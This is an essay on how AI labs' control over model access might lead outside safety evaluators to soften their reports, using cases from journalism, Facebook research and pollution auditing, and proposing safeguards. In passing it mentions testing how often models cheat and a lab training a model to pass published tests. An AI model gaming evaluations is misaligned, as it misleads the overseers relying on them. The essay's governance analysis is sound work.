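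Hao started covering AI when companies still published their data, their models and their own analyses of how well the models worked. She told Mashable that they had since replaced most of this with public relations, and that outsiders often couldn't find out how much energy the models used or even where the data centres were. This trend has favoured the labs, because when they publish less, the people they choose to talk to get more exclusive information.

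### What readers gain from access

Defenders of access argue that it gets facts to the public that would otherwise stay inside the company, and corrects mistakes before publication. It can also produce useful on-the-record admissions from the people responsible. About a week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman told The Verge, a technology news site, that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI screwed up*.

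Altman had volunteered a milder version of this before the interview. Platformer had already quoted a post in which he called the sudden removal of the old models a mistake.

Hao's first profile makes a better case for access. Anyone could read OpenAI's stated values, but she had to spend time inside the company to see how far it departed from them. Readers learned this because she was willing to publish what she saw. Publishing it also lost her contact with the company for three years, so readers then had to do without her access.

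A reporter doesn't need a friendly relationship with a lab to correct errors in her work. She can send the lab her specific claims before publication and ask what is wrong with them, even if it has never given her an interview. Hao offered OpenAI the chance to challenge her criticisms, but it declined, so readers of her book have to look elsewhere for the company's answers. Altman gives some of them in Hagey's book.

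## Does the comparison with journalism hold for researchers and evaluators?

Whether AI labs could capture evaluators and researchers through access depends on an argument with five premises:

1. Outsiders need access to do their work.
2. Labs control that access.
3. Outsiders expect criticism to put it at risk.
4. That expectation changes what they publish.
5. Readers can't correct for the change.

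The first four are the conditions for capture, applied to labs. The fifth is needed for capture to do damage, because a softened report would mislead nobody if readers could work out what the evaluator had held back.

Outside AI researchers and evaluators are in most respects more like the academics who studied Facebook than like reporters. Those academics ran experiments and took measurements, as evaluators do, and Facebook held most of the data they wanted.

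### Investigation without access

Investigators can often do good work without help from the people they investigate. Dana Priest of the Washington Post spent nearly two years on "Top Secret America", her 2010 series about secret counterterrorism units. According to Columbia Journalism Review, government employees frustrated by waste let her see inside the buildings. Researchers can likewise test any AI model once it is on sale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many independent organisations already work through the interfaces that customers use.

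Laura Edelson and her colleagues at New York University investigated Facebook this way. About 16,000 volunteers installed their browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the political ads each volunteer saw and Facebook's information about how advertisers had targeted those ads. The extension also helped the team check Facebook's public library of political ads. Edelson told Julia Angwin in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) that Facebook caught about 90% of the political ads that advertisers hadn't declared. Hundreds of thousands of ads therefore never reached the library.

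In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. The extension kept working, but its volunteers saw only a small fraction of all the ads. Most of the data on the team's public website came from Facebook's library, which the researchers could reach only through their accounts. The website shut down, as did a tool that civil society groups used to watch for misinformation. Gizmodo reported that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists also lost access.

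The extension could reveal errors in the library, but the library covered millions of ads that no volunteer had seen. An evaluator who works only with released models has the equivalent of the extension. She can find serious faults, but she can't see how a lab uses its models internally or warn anyone before a release. The first premise holds for those two tasks but not for much other AI research.

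### Other labs and governments

Evaluators might not depend on any single lab, because labs compete and governments run their own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But a harsh report could bring a harsh one in return, so both companies might soften their criticism.

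Government institutes have had deeper access than most outsiders, and the UK AI Security Institute published its damaging findings about Mythos 5. Legislators have also begun to require outside review. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists an Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's new law creates a process for the state to recognise qualified evaluators, but doesn't require developers to hire one.

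None of these alternatives gives a particular nonprofit the model it wants to test. An audit law stops a lab from refusing every reviewer, but a lab that can choose among reviewers may still be able to refuse one it dislikes. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. The second premise therefore holds for work on a specific unreleased model, though evaluators who can work with several labs have less to lose from a quarrel with one.

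### Why a lab might still punish criticism

Under the credibility condition, a lab gains nothing from an evaluator nobody believes, so it should put up with criticism, and evaluators should know that it will. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can't publish everything that bears on safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and share their conclusions. Those conclusions would be of little use to Anthropic if people thought METR was afraid to criticize it.

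But the condition restrains a lab only where the public can see what the lab is doing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. By mid-October both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were reasonably worried about trade secrets, but another person told Reuters that the information labs want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

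Credibility also protects evaluators as a group better than it protects any one of them. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls them four good picks. If OpenAI dropped the harshest of the four next year, it would still have three credible evaluators. Nothing suggests that it plans to, but an evaluator could still fear being replaced, because the lab might prefer one that is equally respected and easier to deal with.

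Outsiders also find it hard to learn from what happens to other critics, because a company that cuts someone off can usually give a reason other than the criticism. Explaining why Facebook disabled the NYU accounts, Clark (2021) wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* that the extension collected data about people who had never installed it, that Facebook had sent a formal warning in October 2020, and that the researchers had declined a safer set of data on election ads.

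Edelson answered that the supposedly private data belonged to advertisers, whose pages are public, and that a company worried about the extension would have acted against it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had audited the extension for privacy, wrote that Facebook's claims "simply do not hold water", as The Verge's *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’* (2021) reported. Facebook had also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Samuel Levine, then head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, told Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed good-faith research in the public interest.

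The warning came about nine months before the suspension, so Facebook probably wasn't retaliating suddenly for one finding. Clark's complaint that the extension evaded detection may explain why Facebook didn't just block it. But the suspension mainly stopped research on data that Facebook itself had approved, so it makes little sense as a privacy measure.

Edelson and McCoy (2021), who led the NYU research, wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that the suspension's implications for others were more important than the damage to their own work. People who probe AI models face a similar risk of losing access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). METR's experience after criticising Anthropic suggests that the risk can be low, but the third premise requires only that outsiders believe the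 risk exists.

### Test results and the Facebook election studies

Findings should be harder to soften in an evaluation than in a profile. A reporter can flatter a chief executive by changing an adjective, but an evaluator who measures how often a model cheats gets a number, and anyone able to repeat the test can expose a false one. The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election studies show that this protection has limits, because an independent observer judged the research rigorous but still thought the company had influenced it.

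In 2020, 17 outside academics began working with researchers at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. They divided control as follows:

| Matter | Outside academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took none from Meta | Paid for the studies |
| Methods and interpretation | Had the final say | Gave advice, and could refuse on privacy or legal grounds |
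| Changes to the platforms | Chose among existing options, such as a newest-first feed | Ruled out newly invented ones |
| Data | Checked code and watched analyses on a shared screen | Kept the raw data on individual users |
| Order of the papers | Agreed to it | Guided it |
| Publicity | Had their own press team | Issued its own statement |

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's research partnership on the 2020 US election for three years. He attended about 350 online meetings and read drafts, emails and journal reviews. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him about his conclusions in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, after the first four papers came out in Science and Nature. Wagner considered the work trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and said it should not be a model for later collaborations. He wrote,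 in a line reproduced by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

For example, Meta refused to give one team user-level data on who follows whom. After Science had accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. He couldn't tell whether the exchange was an example of this or a misunderstanding.

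Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the on-platform experiments first, which they had told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. Many of the early headlines then suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. But experiments are quicker to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. Meta wanted to release a public statement before the papers came out, but held back when the academics objected. When Meta executive Nick Clegg published his reading of the results, the journal Science disputed it, and Wagner thought Science was right.

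Other researchers later disputed what one of the four papers had measured. In it, Guess and colleagues randomly gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left the others with Facebook's usual algorithm. Users with the usual algorithm saw a 40.9% smaller share of untrustworthy content. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, some of them to make untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they had warned that a different algorithm might give different results.

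Using another set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. If the emergency changes caused all of that drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's advantage without them would have been roughly 22% rather than 41%. The correction should be smaller because the drop overlapped with only the last seven weeks of the three-month experiment, but it could be larger if a surge of election rumours hid part of the changes' effect.

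Nobody has shown that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to make them during a disputed election. But the academics had registered their plans in advance, and this didn't stop the company from altering what they were measuring. A lab creates the same problem when it changes a model after an evaluator has tested it, because the score may be accurate for a version that the public never uses.

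Accurate results can mislead in other ways. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) uses formal models to study an industry that shares only the real findings that suit it, or funds scientists whose honest work already helps it. The tobacco industry, for example, supported a noted asbestos researcher. His findings could be right and still help the industry by drawing attention to other causes of lung disease.

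These cases answer the objection that numbers keep readers safe, but they don't establish the fourth premise. The academics included longtime critics of Facebook, and nothing in Wagner's account suggests they held back a finding for fear of losing access. Meta's influence came from what it supplied, refused and scheduled. METR's admission about its own work is better evidence for the fourth premise, and that admission concerned redactions and omitted claims rather than test scores. An evaluator can also soften a report by choosing not to investigate further. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that restrictive terms could keep evaluators from following up on unexpected findings, and an evaluator worried about losing access might not follow up even without such terms.

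### What disclosure lets readers correct

Readers can take an evaluator's praise of a lab less seriously if they are told that the evaluator depends on it, but research on social media has a poor record of disclosing such ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

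About 49% of the articles had such a tie, but readers could have identified one from the published text in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Editors also had ties, none of which appeared in the published papers.

Even with full disclosure, readers would have to guess how much to correct each report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten evaluators each test a different model and find ten serious faults. Eight report all ten, and two report only five. A reader who knows that reports omit one fault in ten on average scales every report up to match. She then estimates about 11 faults for each of the eight fully reported models and fewer than six for each of the other two. Her estimates are right on average but wrong for every model, with the largest errors for the two whose evaluators held back.

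Readers also can't learn from disclosures about research that nobody did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that industry ties were especially common in studies of how people share misinformation and scarce in studies of how the platforms work. A reader could check every disclosure in the first group without noticing how few papers there were in the second. Disclosure therefore weakens the fifth premise most when the evaluator states exactly what is missing, and least when a whole subject is missing.

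### Three explanations for a mild report

Bak-Coleman and his colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had changed researchers' priorities or had supported researchers whose priorities already suited them. The same problem arises when an evaluator with access to a lab publishes a mild report about it. The evaluator may have softened the report to keep the access, or the lab may have chosen an evaluator who was already inclined to be mild. The evaluator may also have learned, from better information, that the model is safer than it looks from outside.

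All three are plausible for the Facebook studies. The academics' livelihoods didn't depend on Meta, but they had put years into work that Meta could obstruct. Selection is possible too. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, the two professors who assembled the team were recommended by the founders of Social Science One, which builds partnerships between companies and academics. Wagner thought one could argue that Meta had already vetted such people, though the presence of critics on the team is evidence against that.

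The results may also have been true. A later paper from the same project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political ads from users' feeds for the six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout. Outsiders may likewise think a fault in an AI model is more dangerous than it is. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that fuller access can correct overestimates of what a model can do.

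The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when access changes:

| Explanation | An outsider gains access | An outsider loses access | Everyone gets the same guaranteed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | Becomes milder, even on matters the access reveals nothing about | Becomes harsher on the old evidence, unless hoping to get back in | People who already had access become harsher |
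| Selection | Stays as mild as before | Stays as mild as before | The two groups still differ |
| Better information | Changes in either direction, but only where there is new evidence | Keeps the old conclusions and is less sure about new models | People who had no access move towards those who did |

The guarantee in the last column is essential. If everyone got access that the lab could still withdraw, outsiders who had been frank might start softening their criticism too. The difference between the groups would disappear, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the original difference was due to better information.

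In practice, an observer who loses access may become harsher out of anger, and one who gains it may develop a fondness for the staff that no guarantee would undo.

### A study that could separate them

A foundation or a university could test these predictions with the cooperation of one lab. Evaluation teams would apply before knowing what access they would get, and the study would run as follows:

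1. The lab gives the organisers a sealed list of the teams it would have chosen itself.
2. The organisers assign teams to three groups at random. One group gets the model before release and a written promise of the next model, whatever it publishes. Another gets the same model, but the lab decides about the next one after reading the report. The last group gets only the public version.
3. Every team has six weeks with the model and answers the same questions about it.
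4. Each team gives the organisers a confidential record of everything it found, and then writes its public report.
5. Raters who don't know which group a team was in judge the severity of the findings in both documents.

If teams with revocable access write milder reports than teams with guaranteed access, that would suggest they fear losing it, as it would with reporters. A difference between the guaranteed group and the public group would reflect the guaranteed group's better information, and perhaps some fondness for the lab. The sealed list of teams the lab would have picked can be used to test for selection. If labs select for mildness, the listed teams in the public group should write milder reports than the other teams in that group.

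The confidential records matter most, because they would show omissions directly. If a team recorded ten serious faults and published seven, the raters could check whether the three it left out were weaker than the rest.

The study could probably detect only large effects. Suppose teams report ten serious faults on average and typically differ from that by four. With 20 teams in each group, the organisers could reliably detect a difference of about three and a half faults, or 35%, far more than the few per cent that Westphal and his colleagues found among journalists. Comparing each team's public report with its own record would be more sensitive, since it removes the differences between teams. But 60 competent teams might be hard to find, and a lab that knew it was being observed would have good reason to treat its critics well.

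A cheaper study could use agreements that labs have already signed. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to have six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months. Apollo was not among the evaluators Anthropic named in October, so researchers could look at how Apollo's publications about OpenAI change after that work and compare this with any change in its publications about Anthropic over the same period.

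If Apollo became milder only about OpenAI, even on matters its new access gave it no information about, better information would be a poor explanation. So would the selection of evaluators who were already mild, because Apollo would be compared with its own earlier reports. But the comparison would cover only one organisation and a handful of reports. Apollo also generally charges for its evaluations, so the fee might explain any change as much as the access.

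## Terms of access that protect independent judgement

An evaluator who wants to test an unreleased model will always depend on the lab that built it, so no rule can remove the first condition for capture. The other three are easier to change. A law can take some decisions about access away from the lab, a contract can limit what an evaluator loses by criticising the lab, and publication rules can make it harder to hide that findings were softened.

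### Legal rights of access

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose. A company can show that it complies by signing and following a code of practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* noted in January 2026 that many developers had signed but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

A company that signs the code must choose qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate its model. It can skip this evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than a similar one it has already assessed. Once the model is on sale, the company must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, including its reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards.

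The code therefore makes it harder for a lab to avoid evaluation altogether, but the lab still picks the evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still asking experts in June 2026 what independence and qualifications it should require of evaluators. The office has since presented a report on the resulting workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the lab can't drop them because it didn't choose them.

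Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further, because a regulator decides which researchers get data. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and works as follows:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can keep the data secure.
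2. Her project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or the platform's measures against them. She must promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

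This procedure took effect only in October 2025, three years after the EU adopted the law. A separate part of Article 40 covers publicly visible data, which researchers request from the platform itself. Most of the early disputes were about this part. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The legal right evidently did little to help researchers while the platforms still handled their applications.

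Even a regulator that handled applications well might be too slow for unreleased models. A 15-day objection period would have been longer than the UK AI Security Institute's entire three-day test of Claude Opus 4.6. A law for AI models would have to approve evaluators in advance and leave only the details of each test for later. It would also need published criteria like those in Article 40, because a regulator can also favour some evaluators over others.

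American law offers less. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Illinois has already passed a law requiring them, while California's new law merely recognises qualified evaluators. An earlier California law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It protects employees who report dangers, but not outside evaluators. The federal review framework is voluntary. None of these measures gives a particular evaluator a right of access to a particular model.

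Mandatory audits could also go wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system might do more to protect AI companies than people. A lab that had passed a shallow audit could cite it against a critic who had found a more serious problem.

### Guaranteed access and limits on withdrawal

A lab can reduce an evaluator's fear of losing access by promising it for a fixed term, whatever the evaluator publishes. If the promise covers the next three periods, the evaluator can lose access only from the fourth period on. With the earlier numbers (V = 10, δ = 0.9 and q = 0.5), the threshold for publishing a criticism then falls from 45 to about 33. By the last guaranteed period the threshold is back at 45, so the evaluator would be most likely to soften criticism just before renewal. A contract that always required three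 periods' notice would keep the threshold at about 33.

Limiting the reasons for withdrawal has a larger effect. If the lab could end access only for listed reasons, such as a security breach, and an arbitrator checked those reasons, the evaluator might put q at 0.1. Together with the notice period, that would lower the threshold to about 7.

The drawback for the lab is that it may have to keep an evaluator whose work it considers poor. The lab would also need the right to suspend access immediately if it suspected a leak, with the arbitrator reviewing the decision afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar arrangement, with agreements that spell out when a lab may revoke access and quick independent mediation of disputes.

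Evaluators have asked for less than this. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing organisations that includes METR, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The letter, which more than 100 people signed, calls for protection from retaliation over unflattering findings. It gives lawsuits and loss of funding as examples of retaliation, but doesn't mention loss of access to the next model.

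Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of undisclosed industry ties in social media research, finds the same gap in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) argues that the standard can't address the leverage that future access gives labs over current evaluations. He is right that no checklist completed after an evaluation can remove the fear of not being invited back, since only the lab's promise about the next model can do that.

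### Legal protection for good-faith testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "safe harbors" to protect uninvited testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. To qualify, a researcher would have to test under published rules, report problems responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Labs could promise this in their own terms of service without waiting for a law.

The EU code already protects evaluators who receive access after a model's release. Companies that sign it may not retaliate against these evaluators, through legal action or technical measures, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not using confidential user data unlawfully.

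Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Companies can still sue, and the policy leaves doubt about research on other faults, such as discrimination. At the workshop Stanford HAI reported on in 2024, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law should explicitly cover these non-security risks, and that examples of research abandoned out of legal fear would help make the case. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers rarely announce that they've given up a project.

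Safe harbors have drawbacks too. People who want to misuse a model can claim to be testing it, and a lab that has promised not to suspend testers will take longer to stop them. A badly drafted law that protected both the lab and its auditor could also leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that leading AI companies pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to another company after a set period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also recommends rotation, to stop evaluators from growing too familiar with one company.

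The best evidence for this arrangement comes from pollution auditing. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, though true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

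The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the pooled payment contributed. The rechecks may have mattered most, and they are harder to arrange for AI than for smokestacks because a second evaluator needs the lab to provide the same unreleased model.

A fund would also leave the labs in control of access. A lab could pay its share and still refuse to give an evaluator access to the model, so labs would need to be under a duty to admit the evaluators the fund chose. Rotation would also be difficult with so few organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20.

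Philanthropy is the main alternative, but donors can have interests of their own. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many of the forum's members belong to a network that grew with money from the effective altruism movement, and that staff move between this network and the industry. These ties might make evaluators harsher or more lenient, depending on the donor. They are a reason to disclose donors' stakes in AI companies, but they don't show that any finding was biased.

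### Publishing without the lab's approval

The most direct protection against softening is a contract that gives the lab no right to approve the report. The forum's letter calls for the evaluator to have full editorial control. It would let a lab redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a time limit, which the letter doesn't specify. For testing after release, the EU code generally lets a company delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

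Newspapers have faced the same demand. In July 2012 the New York Times reported that aides in the presidential campaign were routinely editing quotations before letting reporters use them. That September the paper told its reporters to refuse an interview if the source insisted on approving quotations afterwards. The new policy still let a reporter and a source agree in advance what would be on the record. Evaluators can likewise settle beforehand which kinds of information are confidential, and then refuse to negotiate over the text.

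A lab should still see a draft, because evaluators make mistakes. METR's pilot showed that companies could comment without having a veto. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes documenting the company's objections and, where appropriate, including them in the final record, so that readers can see how the auditor answered. But it allows the company to write the public summary of an audit, provided the auditor attests that the summary is fair. That gives the lab more influence than the forum's letter would, because a summary can be fair in every sentence and still put the worst finding last.

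### Separating negotiators from reviewers

An evaluator can also protect its judgement by dividing work among its staff. Newspapers traditionally separate the people who sell advertising from those who write the news. Similarly, an evaluator could have one employee negotiate with labs for models and documents, and another decide what the report says without knowing what the first is asking for. The second employee would then have less reason to drop a criticism that might lead a lab to refuse a pending request for its next model.

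This is hard with 15 or 20 staff. The negotiator also needs to know which findings are uncertain in order to ask for the right evidence, so the two would have to discuss the science without discussing the relationship.

Reviewers can avoid a relationship with the company when a product is already on sale. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, buys the products it rates from ordinary shops. An evaluator could likewise buy an ordinary account and check whether the released model behaves like the one the lab supplied. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that special treatment would spoil a test of how well a lab detects misuse across its customers' accounts. Such a test may break the lab's terms of use, so it needs a safe harbor.

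### Making gaps in the record visible

The simplest remedy for silent exits is for the evaluator and the lab to announce an assessment when it begins, so that readers will notice if no report follows. But some labs might then decline to take part, especially in a pilot, when nobody knows how it will turn out.

Publishing the number of companies that withdrew is a compromise between naming them and concealing their exit. In the earlier example of a silent exit, readers saw serious problems at one company in five. If the report said that six had started and one had withdrawn, readers would know that the true number was one or two in six, without learning which company had left. This works less well when only two or three companies take part, because people can guess which one withdrew.

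*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that evaluators register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see results, so that readers can detect what a report omits. If the plan were public, the lab could train its model to pass the tests, so the evaluator could deposit a sealed copy with an outside body and release it with the report. The evaluator can still add questions later and mark them as unplanned.

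Readers also need the terms of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were not public. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template that covers who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the work. To be useful against capture, such a card should also give:

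- payments and free tokens from the lab, with their value and when they run out
- any access the evaluator requested and didn't get
- the number of redactions, the reason for each, and whether the missing text supported or weakened the conclusions
- who could block publication, and whether the lab has promised future access

The third item would have shown readers of METR's pilot report how much supporting detail companies had removed. If a lab objects that even the position of a redaction reveals something, the report could state only the total.

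Questions on a disclosure form need careful wording. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist that Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that its employment question covers only work for the lab or a direct competitor during the evaluation. An evaluator who left the lab last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

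Bak-Coleman gives an example from METR's assessment of Anthropic before its stock market listing. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still no. His source is METR's own disclosures, so the problem is more the question than METR's candour. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI from inside. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement.

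Stricter rules would exclude some of the people best able to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting recent lab employees take narrow technical roles on an audit while barring anyone with direct shares in the company from leading it. It also warns that the usual limits on income from one client, 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees, may be unworkable. An auditor that served only five frontier labs equally would get 20% of its fees from each.

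Disclosure is easier to adopt than the other remedies, but it mostly helps readers who already know what to look for. It also doesn't make the evaluator any less afraid of losing access.

### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* combines rules on access and independence in four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

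| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, its reasoning text and some internal information | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | The model without safeguards, safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Gaps between working for labs and auditing them, several sources of income, published terms | $1 million or more |
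| AAL-3, high | Years | All models and any system, process or decision | Pay from someone other than the lab, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with short-notice inspections | Several independently chosen teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what it tells them, so they could miss deliberate concealment. AAL-2 can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to detect even a determined attempt to deceive. In January 2026, the paper described only AAL-1 as achievable immediately, with AAL-2 expected by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4, which still needed new technology, as uncertain.

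The scale mainly measures how hard it would be for a lab to fool its auditors, but it ties this to a separate matter, how free the auditors are to report what they find. Oddly, this gives the weakest protection to auditors at AAL-1, whose contracts are the shortest and so need renewal most often. Pay from an independent source comes only at AAL-3, although it needs no new technology. At the paper's prices, the smallest contribution in the plan for a common fund, $10 million, would cover at least 16 audits at AAL-1.

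The paper urges progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know these pressures well but whose organisations would also gain from demand for audits.

### What the labs want to protect

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside testing from the companies' point of view. It says outside assessors can serve three functions: confirming the developer's own work by repeating the developer's tests or checking its reasoning, testing its safety claims with different methods, or supplying expertise and additional staff for its internal assessments.

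Only the first two provide a check on the lab. A biologist who designs an internal test for a developer may do excellent work, but the public has no reason to treat it as an independent assessment. A report should therefore state which job its author had.

The companies' account leaves the timing and depth of outside assessment largely to the developer, as does one developer's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for third-party replication because the developer offered to work with outsiders only if it thought a release warranted it.

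The sharpest disagreement is over how much assessors should see. The Frontier Model Forum wants them to get only "the minimum information necessary", while the AI Evaluator Forum wants access equal to that of a lab's highly privileged employees. The companies have a good argument for limiting access, since each extra person who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) makes them easier to steal. But an assessor often can't tell which documents matter before reading them, and a lab that decides what is necessary also decides what the assessor can discover. The companies have moved towards allowing more outside access since 2025. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) describes key AI companies as having committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

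The Frontier Model Forum leaves funding and the sharing of findings for later work. It does list independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, so its position doesn't require labs to control the text. Most of their concerns have a narrower solution:

| What the lab wants to protect | A term that protects it | What stays with the evaluator | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and internal systems | Work on the lab's premises or on devices it monitors, by vetted staff | Choice of tests, and notes the lab can't read | Slower work, and a risk that the lab watches the tests |
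| Trade secrets | Redaction of agreed categories by a deadline, with an arbitrator for disputes | Conclusions, and the right to say that evidence is missing | A less persuasive public report |
| Details that could help an attacker | A full account for the lab and trusted government bodies, and a general one for the public | The decision to report that the danger exists | Outsiders can't repeat the test |
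| Accuracy | A draft for comment | The final wording | Some delay |

The third row follows *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED). It advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, instructions for defeating safeguards and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. They should still describe how they built and checked the test, and disclose their relationship with the developer. Under this advice, evaluators decide what to withhold, so a lab can't use safety as an excuse to remove an embarrassing result.

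Technology may eventually ease the conflict over monitored devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to protect Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's tests from Anthropic. So far the method has worked only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

### When the lab can still say no

Except where a law applies, a lab can respond to any of these terms by sharing less, as some companies did when Regulation FD stopped them from guiding analysts privately. For example, a lab could give an evaluator full control over what it publishes but show it very little.

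Suppose an evaluator under weak terms finds ten serious faults and reports eight. Under strict terms, the lab withholds its internal records, so the evaluator finds only six faults but reports them all. The public learns of more faults under the weak terms, which is better for getting them fixed. But the strict terms would be better for comparing two labs that gave the same access, because a difference between their reports couldn't come from an evaluator leaving faults out.

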